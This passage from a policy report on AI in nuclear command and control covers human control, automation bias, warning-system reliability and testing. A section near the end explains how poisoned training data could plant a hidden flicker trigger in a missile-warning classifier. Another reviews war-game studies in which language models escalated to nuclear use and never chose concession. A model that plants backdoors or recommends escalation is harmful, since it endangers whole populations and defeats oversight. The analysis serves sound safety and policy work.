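Some people would say that there is little to explain because the gap is mostly in the written rules on military AI. Nuclear forces have operated for decades under strict controls, such as the American codes, locks, two-person rule and independent sensors, all of which are much stronger than a REAIM principle that humans should remain responsible. Outside rules could even do harm if diplomats unfamiliar with warning systems banned software that would have reduced false alarms.

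AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds the political argument that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not want to give up the power to order a nuclear launch. In China, that power rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party. The article argues that a US president who proposed letting AI decide on nuclear war would not stay in office long, because only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". It also argues that the billions now going into military AI are not funding its use in nuclear decisions.

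This explanation is persuasive about the order to launch. Existing procedures do more than a declaration could to prevent a machine from giving that order, and the Pentagon officials had reason to find McGuire's suggestion odd. But popular debate concentrates on launch authority, as CSIS's *Left of Launch* observes, while the likely uses of AI come much earlier in the process. A leader who would never hand over the decision may still rely on software that reports what is happening. Opinion polls don't show how much an officer with a few minutes to act will trust a familiar system.

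Most of the old safeguards do not help here, because codes and locks do not block a valid order that a president gives because of a false report. Independent sensors protect against false reports only if they fail independently. If one program merges the satellite and radar data before anyone sees them, a fault in that program can corrupt both, so that they seem to confirm each other when they share the same error. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist whom Su and colleagues cite in their later study, worries instead that opaque AI in nuclear control systems could leave officials doubting its output in an emergency, which locks would not prevent either.

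Two further weaknesses remain however good the American procedures are. First, Saltini points out that systems adjacent to nuclear command, though not part of it, can affect escalation, and nuclear safety rules may not apply to them. Second, outsiders know far less about the safeguards in the other eight nuclear-armed states, and rules that outsiders cannot read may prevent accidents but do not reassure rivals.

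So the objection narrows the gap but doesn't close it. It also shows that nuclear institutions could write most of the new rules themselves, although supporters of such rules sometimes assume they must come from an international body. The rules would need to cover faults specific to machine learning, such as a model's poor performance on events unlike its training data. No principle agreed at a summit covers such faults in that detail for nuclear systems.

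### What diplomacy could change

Lack of attention is the easiest cause to fix, and has largely been fixed already. McGuire now describes AI in nuclear decisions as a high-level risk that people think about every day. The inherited focus on autonomous weapons has weakened too, since the UN's general debate covers warning and decision support. Careful drafting can help with the worry about legitimizing arsenals, as the Seoul sentence suggests, but the underlying dispute will last as long as some states have nuclear weapons and others have given up the right to them.

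Competition is harder to deal with, but it comes from relations between governments, not from the weapons. Rivals have limited their nuclear forces before, when each believed that the other would do the same. Because limits on software are hard to verify, that belief is difficult to create, which makes the problem of competition worse.

Secrecy is unavoidable, at least for technical details. Even a state with goodwill could not sensibly publish the weaknesses of its warning software, because doing so would show an enemy how to blind or deceive it. Verification is difficult because of the nature of both software and nuclear weapons. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot detect which model processes the radar data. Inspectors might be able to find out, but they would have to enter the most closely guarded parts of the system.

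These constraints still leave room for some measures. Su and colleagues propose that nuclear-armed states first extend the promise of human control to all nine of them, then tell one another which nuclear systems would worry them most if equipped with advanced AI. The second step requires less disclosure than a technical standard would, because a government can name the uses of AI that would alarm it in a rival's forces without describing its own.

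## Human control, tested on the 1983 Soviet false alarm

Governments that promise human control over nuclear weapons assume that a person in the right place can recognise a machine's mistake and stop it. The best-known example is from 26 September 1983, when Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov judged a computer's report of an American missile attack to be false. The computer used no machine learning, but it had done most of the interpretation before Petrov saw anything, so the case is a good test of what a human in the loop needs.

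### What happened on 26 September 1983

Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The country had previously relied on ground radars, which could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, leaving leaders perhaps 15 minutes to decide. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the satellites, called Oko ("eye"), as an attempt to extend this to about 30 minutes by detecting the launch itself.

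The Oko satellites looked at the edge of the Earth from a grazing angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected by clouds and snow. That night one satellite, Cosmos 1382, was about 32,000 kilometres up, almost exactly in line with the sun and the missile fields around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over Montana reflected sunlight straight into the infrared sensor. As different clouds caught the light, the system reported five launches, one after another. This is a reconstruction, but it fits what the Soviet Union apparently did the next year, when it began watching the same fields from a second angle with a satellite in a different orbit.

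If the reconstruction is right, the sensor worked properly, although Su and colleagues call the event a malfunction. It detected real infrared light, which the software misclassified because its designers had not allowed for the alignment.

Petrov described what he saw in an interview for BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). The screen showed the word "launch" and gave the alert's reliability as "highest". After the fifth report, the wording changed to "missile strike". He had several reasons to doubt the alert. He had learned in training that an American attack would be massive, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. Operators watching the American missile forces by other means told him they had registered nothing. The clarity of the alert also made him suspicious, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he was not sure one could have done so under those conditions.

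Stanislav Petrov's instructions were to go by the computer, with the other operators serving only as support. He still phoned army headquarters and reported a fault. He later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50, and he knew he had been right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

Accounts differ on what Petrov's call prevented. According to the BBC, he kept the alarm from his superiors. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since officers there seem to have phoned him for more information. In *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, says that any launch alert went automatically through the air defence forces and the General Staff to the national leadership. If so, Petrov withheld only his confirmation of the alarm.

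Podvig also says that Soviet leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, which only enabled the system to carry a launch order, and would have fired only after nuclear detonations on Soviet soil. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," he told Korducki. Bruce Blair, an American expert on Cold War nuclear command, believed that leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated if their officers had told them an attack was under way. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that a mistaken launch might have been possible if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false reports instead of five.

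Podvig's more detailed account makes it hard to defend the claim that Petrov alone saved the world. But it describes a procedure, and nobody knows whether frightened leaders would have followed it. Petrov was one of several safeguards, and he correctly judged the alarm to be false.

### What human control means for autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed what a person in Petrov's position needs mainly in connection with autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2015 that people keep significant control over the selection and attack of targets. By 2024 states had developed a longer list, which a UN report summarized and Su and colleagues repeat in their later study. Humans should have:

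- enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with international law
- the ability to exercise judgement
- the power to limit the weapon's tasks and targets, and the duration, area and scale of its use
- the power to change its objectives
- the power to interrupt it or switch it off

Petrov had only part of this. He had some independent information, and he used his judgement although his instructions discouraged it. He had no say over what the system was for, and if alarms went up the chain automatically, he could only contradict one, not stop it.

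States disagree about what to call the standard and what it requires. Many campaigners use "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) argues that the content matters more than the term, and that a treaty should ban any system that inherently lacks such control. Russia rejects the word "meaningful" and considers any discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement" inappropriate. It may worry that once states agree on degrees of control, others can judge a Russian system to have too little.

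Russian officers are less reserved about their own nuclear forces. Su and colleagues quote Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, as saying in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the technology had not been fully studied. He added that the weapons need "constant human attention". By saying "currently", he left room to change his mind later, but his position on the nuclear decision itself is close to the Western one.

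The United States mostly avoids the word "control" for conventional weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Defenders of this wording say that "human in the loop" misleadingly suggests that someone steers the weapon from launch to impact, which is usually impossible. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, for instance by deciding where and when to use the weapon.

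US policy is stricter for nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Having two standards makes sense because a nuclear mistake would be so much worse. However, it is unclear which standard applies to software that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, such as the missile-tracking program for which the Pentagon sought bids in 2026.

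The compromise wording in Geneva is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in the experts' draft of December 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). In September 2026, 128 states agreed on a text by consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), but they did not settle what its terms mean. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

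Applying the idea of human control to nuclear weapons also revives the worry about legitimizing them. Su and colleagues report that officials from non-nuclear states raised this worry in closed meetings, and that such doubts led the United States to drop the sentence on human control from its 2023 declaration. Their report is more direct evidence about the deletion than the wording of the later Seoul text, though it comes from researchers, not the governments concerned.

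### The same alarm with AI in four places

Suppose the same sunlight reached the same sensor today, in several scenarios where AI does a different job in each. A person in the loop could prevent a mistake only if they had some reason to doubt the machine and some way to act on that doubt.

Machine learning would change the detection stage less than one might expect, because software already classified signals as launches in 1983. A model trained on images of missile plumes could also mistake reflected sunlight for a launch, since its training data might not include sunlight reflected at that angle. Petrov would still have had the other operators' reports and the strangely small number of missiles. But he might have been less suspicious of a system that had correctly distinguished clouds from missiles for a decade than he was of one in its first year of service.

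Data fusion is more dangerous, as an American case shows. Podvig (2023) reconstructs the case from declassified documents in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) received data from all the warning sensors and sent its analysis to three other command centres. Those centres also received data directly from the satellites and radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, so they could check NORAD's analysis of such an attack against the sensor data. For intercontinental missiles, they depended more heavily on NORAD's analysis.

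On 3 June 1980, a faulty 47-cent chip caused false warnings of a missile attack by inserting the digit 2 into a message that NORAD sent constantly to check its circuits. At 2:25 a.m., a display at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. NORAD had detected nothing, but the duty officer ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. A screen at the Pentagon's command centre showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. The centre eventually convened a conference of senior officers, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

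Officers could recognise the error by checking the raw sensor data and by noticing that the numbers made no sense. Forden notes that the displays jumped between totals and disagreed with each other, and that many officers took the alarm less seriously than one the previous November, when someone had accidentally loaded a realistic training tape into the warning computer. A program that merged all the data into one picture could remove both checks. Every command centre would see the same display, and if developers had trained the program on simulated attacks, its mistakes might well look like a plausible attack, as the training tape did, rather than like the faulty chip's inconsistent totals.

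Podvig imagines replacing the 1980 display with an assessment screen produced by a sophisticated algorithm. Phoning NORAD might not help, he writes, if NORAD did not know how the software had produced the screen either. The human in the loop would then have nothing to check the software's assessment against. Designers can avoid this by keeping the separate sensor feeds visible and leaving at least one of them out of the software that combines them.

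They would also have to show what each sensor could have detected so far. Ground radars cannot detect missiles in the first minutes after a launch, because the missiles are still below the horizon. An officer who sees "no radar contact" needs to know whether this is evidence against the satellite warning or whether it is too early for radar to detect an attack.

When AI has an advisory role, the danger shifts from the duty officer to the generals and political leaders. A language model summarizing the situation for the Soviet General Staff in September 1983 could have mentioned the planned deployment of American missiles in Europe, a forthcoming NATO exercise and the recent shooting down of a South Korean airliner by Soviet fighters. None of these facts was evidence that missiles were in the air, but a fluent summary could have made them seem to corroborate the alarm.

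The same model could also have helped by generating a summary that included the reasons for doubt: the satellite system was new, five missiles were an odd way to start a war, and the sun was directly behind the missile fields as seen from the satellite. Anyone who knew this alignment was a danger could have calculated the sun's position with ordinary software. A general would have the means to disagree with either summary only if he knew that a machine had written it and could trace each statement to its source. Shanahan warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation.

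This kind of influence is becoming more likely. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", for analysing and interpreting large streams of data. He did not say that they are part of nuclear command and control, but his statement goes further than his predecessor's plans from a year earlier.

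Transmission is different because the people who receive an order are not expected to judge the warning behind it. A missile crew can check whether an order is authentic, but has no data to check whether the attack is real. If AI only chose the radio route for the message, a human in the loop could catch only a garbled or unauthorized order. A system that automatically issued a step such as the Soviet preliminary command as soon as satellites reported an attack would be a greater risk. It would not launch anything, but it would remove a point at which generals could pause. The power to interrupt, on the Geneva list, has to apply before this stage because nobody can disable a land-based missile in flight.

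### Experiments on automation bias

People may defer to an automated system even when they have the means to disagree with it. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called automation bias, for decades, mostly in aviation and medicine.

The study closest to national security is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as belonging to their own side or an adversary. Participants gave an answer, saw advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and descriptions of the adviser as highly tested also affected the results. If the pattern holds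 for soldiers, a warning crew given a short introductory course on AI could be more likely to trust it too much than a crew given no course.

An older experiment is closer to Petrov's problem, in which other observers contradicted what his screen showed. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), gave 80 students a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. On events the aid failed to flag, students without it responded correctly 97 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for students with it. Students followed the aid's wrong recommendations in about two-thirds of cases, even though other instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

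A newer trial suggests that training does not fully solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on AI and asked them to diagnose six written cases with optional advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others.

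These experiments show that people are often misled by wrong advice even when they have access to correct information. But the participants were students, members of the public and a small group of doctors, none of whom worked in a nuclear command centre, so the percentages do not transfer to that setting. The experiments also did not test Shanahan's claim that the bias grows under extreme stress and time pressure.

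The events of June 1980 are weaker evidence in one way, because nobody controlled the conditions, but they involved real crews. Three days after the first alarm, NORAD put its computers back into the faulty configuration to reproduce the error. The false missiles reappeared, and the Strategic Air Command again sent crews to their bombers to start the engines. It ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false display. The response may have been automation bias, or it may have been sensible caution, since starting engines is reversible and a fault three days earlier did not rule out a real attack. Podvig argues that officers followed checklists written for a Soviet attack that could come at any minute, and that no checklist had an entry for not trusting the display. He concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything".

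### Human error and the promise of more time

People who favour AI in warning systems can reply that Petrov's case is weak evidence that human judgement is a reliable safeguard, because the outcome depended on who was on duty. By his own account he was guessing. He also thought that a colleague on the same shift would have raised the alarm, because Petrov was the only officer on his team with a civilian education and the others had learned to obey orders.

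Petrov's best argument, that nobody starts a war with five missiles, would not have ruled out an attack that began with just one. In January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a large Norwegian research rocket whose flight resembled that of a single American missile sent to blind Russian radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase that connects the Russian president with his military advisers. Forden thinks the Russians were reassured by their satellites, which showed no launches from American missile fields, so in this case the calming evidence came from machines.

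Machines also have to do most of the sorting. In 1979 and 1980, the American warning system recorded 1,500 to 2,000 events a year that led to a first conference call, and officers judged fewer than 100 a year to be potential threats to North America. Better software could reduce that load and let crews give more attention to the serious cases. Shanahan accepts that AI will match or exceed people at more and more security tasks, and that people will always be fallible, but he does not think this makes AI the right answer in every case.

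The argument that AI gives decision-makers more time is harder to assess. The Oko satellites, an earlier attempt to gain time, were meant to give Soviet leaders another 15 minutes. Soon after entering service, they produced a false alarm that the radars alone would not have produced, but the extra minutes also made it possible to wait for the radars. New warning software could likewise cause false alarms while providing some of the time needed to check them.

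Sometimes there may be too little time for anyone to check. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said that in May 2025 the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Faster software might add a few seconds, but not enough for two command centres to talk. A person who approves a machine's assessment in half a minute meets the definition of a human in the loop but has little control. The better remedy in such cases is a nuclear posture that does not require this judgement before the missile lands.

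### What an operational rule would have to specify

Su and colleagues suggest that states discuss human control in nuclear settings separately from the Geneva talks, looking at specific functions and systems. The 1983 and 1980 alarms indicate what those discussions would have to cover.

A rule would first have to list the steps that need a human, including those before the decision to launch, such as confirming a warning, raising the alert level and issuing a preliminary command. Otherwise, a government could decide that a program that merges sensor data is merely technical and not "critical" under the 2022 wording.

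It would then have to specify what each of those people must be able to see. An earlier version of the Geneva draft required states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch objected that the later draft had dropped this language and asked for its return. For a warning officer, "traceable" should mean being able to trace the assessment on the screen back to the satellite and radar readings. "Explainable" is harder to achieve with large machine-learning models, so a nuclear rule should not depend on it. A second source that the model has not processed would protect the officer better than an explanation from the same model.

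The officer also needs permission to disagree with the warning system. Petrov had to go against his instructions. He was later reprimanded for mistakes in his logbook, and he believed the investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat for a flawed system. A usable rule would put "I do not trust this reading" on the checklist, specify whom to call next, and protect an officer who chooses that option in good faith. It would also need a default for unresolved doubt. The safer default is to keep the alert level unchanged while someone checks, though commanders who fear losing their bombers on the ground will resist it.

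The rule should specify how much time crews must have to compare the sources, or at least list the actions they may not take on the machine's assessment alone when they don't have enough time. Governments can set these figures internally if they want to keep them secret.

Being able to switch a system off is of little use without a replacement. After the second alarm in June 1980, NORAD moved to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. A modern equivalent would be a warning process that crews can run without the AI model and practise often enough to trust.

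Finally, a military cannot know whether its human in the loop controls anything unless it tests the arrangement. The laboratory studies suggest planting convincing false alarms in exercises and counting how often crews reject them. The exercises should also include realistic simulated attacks, so that crews do not learn to dismiss every alarm.

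## Reliability, tested on an AI missile-warning system

Exercises with planted false alarms can show how often a crew catches a machine's mistakes, but not how often the machine makes them. The general rules on military AI are more useful on the machine's reliability than on human control. Between them, the US declaration and the REAIM texts call on developers to test a system throughout its life, for each use it will have, and to train it on good data from documented sources. They also call on armed forces to monitor the system in service and protect its software and data from tampering.

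Nuclear commands already do some of this. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 US Strategic Command instruction that treats NC3 as a system officers can test and quantifies the reliability of its procedures. Planners use the results to calculate expected damage to targets, so the numbers seem to measure whether weapons would work when ordered. For a warning system, officers need a different measure, the probability that an alarm is true.

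### How often an alarm would be real

This section uses the example of an imaginary classifier, a machine-learning model that labels each heat source a satellite detects as either a missile attack or harmless. All the numbers are illustrative and describe no real system.

The satellites see 1,000 harmless events a year, such as sunlit clouds, gas flares and space launches. The classifier mistakes one harmless event in 10,000 for an attack. It never misses a real attack, and a real attack comes once in 10,000 years. Over those 10,000 years the satellites see 10 million harmless events, which produce 1,000 false alarms, and one attack, which produces one true alarm:

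chance that an alarm is real = 1 ÷ (1 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%

The classifier correctly classifies 99.99 percent of harmless events and catches every attack, yet about 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false because harmless events are so much more common than attacks. A vendor could truthfully advertise 99.99 percent accuracy, but an officer who took that as the chance that an alarm was real would overestimate it by a factor of about a thousand.

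Adding an independent radar that confirms every real attack but only one in 100 false alarms would leave ten false alarms and one real one in 10,000 years. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real would rise to 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. To get the same improvement from the satellite alone, engineers would have to make the classifier's false-alarm rate 100 times lower.

The result also depends on how likely an attack was to begin with, which nobody knows. If an attack came once in 100 years instead of once in 10,000, an alarm from the satellite alone would be real 9 percent of the time and a confirmed one 91 percent. Leaders would therefore have some reason to take an alarm more seriously during a war than in peacetime. But a war also produces more rocket launches, explosions and fires for the classifier to misread, so there would also be more false alarms.

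### Two sensors and one model

The radar helps less if one model reads both sets of data, because a fault in the model can then affect both. The table shows how much less it helps, assuming that the radar seems to confirm every false alarm caused by such a fault but still only one in 100 other false alarms.

| Share of false alarms caused by the shared model | Confirmed false alarms in 10,000 years | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
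|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9% |
| 1% | 20 | 5% |
| 10% | 109 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 505 | 0.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.1% |

If a fault shared by both sensors causes one false alarm in 100, nearly half of the gain is lost. At one in ten, most of it is lost, even though the screen still shows two sensors in agreement.

Sources of warning can lose their independence even if they do not share a model. The American false alarm of November 1979 came from a training tape. A realistic tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI system combining every sensor would almost certainly have reported a real attack. Only someone who could check information beyond the sensor data, such as whether an exercise was under way, could have found the mistake. A general accuracy requirement does not address this problem.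 A nuclear version would have to require that at least one source of warning share no software, training data or input channel with the others.

### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

The example assumed a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, but a real developer would have to demonstrate it. If that is the true rate, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a false alarm is 0.9999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5 percent at about 30,000 trials. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 trials with no false alarms. If one occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 47,000.

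At 1,000 harmless events a year, 30,000 trials take 30 years. Archived sensor data would shorten this if the sensors haven't changed much. Testing the satellite and radar together is impractical, because confirming their combined rate of one in a million would take three million trials, or 3,000 years. Engineers would have to test each sensor alone and multiply the results, which is valid only if the two are independent.

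Testing how often the classifier misses an attack is even harder. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 100 would take about 300 attacks, and there have been none. Missile tests and space launches provide real plumes, but not hundreds at once from an enemy trying to hide them. Almost all the data for training and testing the classifier on large attacks therefore has to come from a simulator.

The robotics researcher Andrew Fishberg describes the problem with simulated data in a chapter of *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. Simulated data always differs from reality in some way, and a model that learns the simulator's quirks can do well in every simulated test and then fail in service. A warning classifier is especially exposed to this because its harmless examples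 would mostly be real recordings and its attacks mostly artificial. It could learn to tell recordings from simulations instead of clouds from missiles, and might then classify a real attack as harmless because the data resembles the real recordings it was trained on.

Even 30,000 trials are also weak evidence of reliability if they resemble one another. A rare alignment of sun and clouds probably caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Trials without that alignment would have missed the problem, however many were run, and a simulator written by the warning system's designers would probably have left it out too.

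Fishberg's own example is self-driving cars. Human drivers face roughly a one-in-a-million chance of death per hour on the road. Proving by test drives that a car is 1,000 times safer would take about a billion hours, or more than 110,000 years of continuous driving. Any change to the car restarts the count. These restarts make the demand for testing across the life cycle hard to meet. A warning model needs updates when a rival deploys a new missile or a sensor ages, and each update weakens the evidence from earlier tests. A state could reasonably decide to update rarely and to run each new version beside the old one for years before crews rely on it.

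Monitoring the system in service is limited by the same shortage of events. With one false alarm every ten years, a crew could wait decades to learn that the rate had doubled. It would learn more from near misses, such as harmless events that the model scored just below the alarm threshold, or cases where the satellite and the radar disagreed. These happen more often, and an engineer can investigate each one.

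### What a mathematical proof can cover

Fishberg's answer to the limits of testing is formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system meets a requirement. They need a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, and a requirement precise enough to write as a formula. He compares this to building a bridge. Civil engineers calculate from the known strength of steel and concrete that the bridge will carry, say, a hundred 80,000-pound trucks, rather than piling on trucks until it falls down. They then inspect it to check that their assumptions still hold.

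For a warning classifier, engineers might prove that sensor noise below a stated level can never change the output from "harmless" to "attack", or that the system can't issue an alert when the total infrared signal is under some minimum. Such a proof covers every input within the stated limits, including those no tester thought of. It also makes repairs easier, because if engineers replace a sensor, they only have to check that the new one meets the proof's assumptions, and the proof still holds for the whole system.

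Formal verification can't prove that the classifier will raise an alarm only when missiles are really coming. Nobody can write a formula for everything that looks like a missile from space, and a proof holds only if its assumptions are true. The Soviet software could have had a valid proof and still failed in 1983, if the proof had assumed that sunlight never reached the sensor at that angle. Formal verification can show that engineers built the system to its specification, but checking whether the specification suits the job, which testing standards call validation, still depends on knowledge of the world.

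Fishberg sorts nuclear uses of AI into six levels, from 0 to 5, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. Level 0 is classical signal processing. At level 1, machine learning helps to interpret sensor data, as in the imaginary classifier. AI summarizes information at level 2, recommends strategies at level 3, and does both at level 4, where a human approves the result. Level 5 is a fully automated launch system. He expects strong proofs only at level 1, where inputs and limits are numbers, and concedes that even there, certifying neural networks is a young field with open questions.

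Above that level, the requirement itself is the obstacle, because "a fair summary of the evidence" has no agreed formula. Fishberg cites a theorem, derived in 2016 and 2017, which shows that if the thing a classifier looks for is more common in one group than another, and the classifier makes any errors, it can't have equal error rates of every kind for both groups. The theorem comes from debates about fairness, but it also applies to missile warning. If one region launches far more missiles than another, and a classifier has the same false-alarm and detection rates for both, its alarms are more likely to be correct for the first region. Someone has to judge which kind of equality matters, because that can't be proved mathematically.

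He wants states to extend the taboo on nuclear use to AI that nobody can verify. Taken literally, this would keep language models out of nuclear command. It would also require developers of sensor software to prove a good deal before deploying it.

### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Testing and proof usually assume that nobody is trying to make the system fail, but a rival state has good reason to try. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by an AI policy fellow, warns that poisoned training data or tampered code can plant a backdoor in a model used for nuclear command.

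To attack the imaginary classifier this way, someone with access to the training data could add a few hundred images of missile plumes that flicker in an unusual pattern, labeled as gas flares. The model would learn to treat the flicker as a sign of a harmless source. It would still classify ordinary plumes correctly, and it would pass its tests because no test image contains the flicker. Years later, the attacker could build missiles whose engines produce it. With the labels reversed, the same method could make a harmless heat source look like an attack, which a third party might want to do during a crisis between two others.

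The 30,000 clean trials don't protect against this failure, because they measure failures that happen by chance and an attacker causes this one deliberately. The scarcity of real data makes the problem worse, because a developer who relies on simulated missile attacks has to guard the simulator as carefully as the model. A developer who buys a model trained elsewhere may be unable to find out what was in its training data.

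An adversary can also attack a model that has already been trained, by working out which inputs it misreads and then producing them. The memo calls for red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack the system, including its human operators, with every known method. It also recommends tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. But red teams can only try the attacks they know, and the memo points out that an exploit can spread unnoticed because large models are opaque.

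The general demand for protection from tampering therefore applies well to nuclear systems, but a nuclear programme would have to apply it more strictly and record where every training example came from. A separate source of warning would help here too, because then a backdoor could not blind every sensor at once.

### Language models in nuclear war games

After a classifier raises an alarm, a language model might summarize the situation or suggest responses. Its reliability is harder to measure than the classifier's, because there is no agreed right answer about what the president should do. Researchers have instead put language models into simulated crises and recorded what they choose.

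In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) let models run invented nations. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases the resulting arms races ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis that had no nuclear options. The models were often more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their answers. Both studies used models that are now old.

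In 2025 Payne and Alloui-Cros tested newer models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an abstract game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, moved from that game to nuclear crises. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate accidents.

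At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule raised a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who ran only the games without deadlines would have considered the model restrained. Payne admits that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. But missile warning always comes with a deadline, so anyone testing a model for that setting should include one.

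Jensen and colleagues used a simpler design with far more data. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team created versions by changing which country made the decision and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered every version five times by multiple choice, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose nuclear use itself less than 2 percent of the time.

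How much the answers varied matters more for reliability than their averages do. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this variation comes from a setting that makes a model's output vary, which the researchers left at a common value. An armed force could lower it to get more repeatable answers, but that would not make the answers better. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

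The average rate of nuclear options also varied with the country in the decision-maker's role, from 31 percent for North Korea to 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ. An intelligence analyst who asked a model what North Korea would do might get an answer that sensibly reflects its doctrine or one that repeats what American newspapers write about it, and could not easily tell which.

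The language of a prompt should matter less than the country, but it also has an effect. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models play a contest between two invented nations over a resource, varying only the language of the prompt. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues. A warning officer would be unlikely to accept a system whose assessments varied with the language used.

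None of these percentages predicts what a model would do in a real crisis. GPT-5.2, which took part in both of the large 2026 studies, used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games but almost never in the multiple-choice test, so the design of the study evidently accounts for much of the result. Payne's games had winners and losers, and some scenarios told a player that the opportunity might not come again. In Touchent's game, only one side had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game immediately. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a strike, and took part only when the question was a move in an academic game. The multiple-choice test left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information, which a real adviser would probably suggest first. It also had no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether experts would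 have been more consistent.

The studies are better evidence about testing. If changing the deadline, language or question format can alter a model's advice this much, a test under one set of conditions does little to predict its advice under another. The Pathways to Action would restrict each system to the uses for which it has passed its tests. For a language model near nuclear command, a "use" would have to mean a particular version of the model with particular instructions and documents, and each would have to be tested repeatedly under time pressure.

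### A safety goal borrowed from reactors

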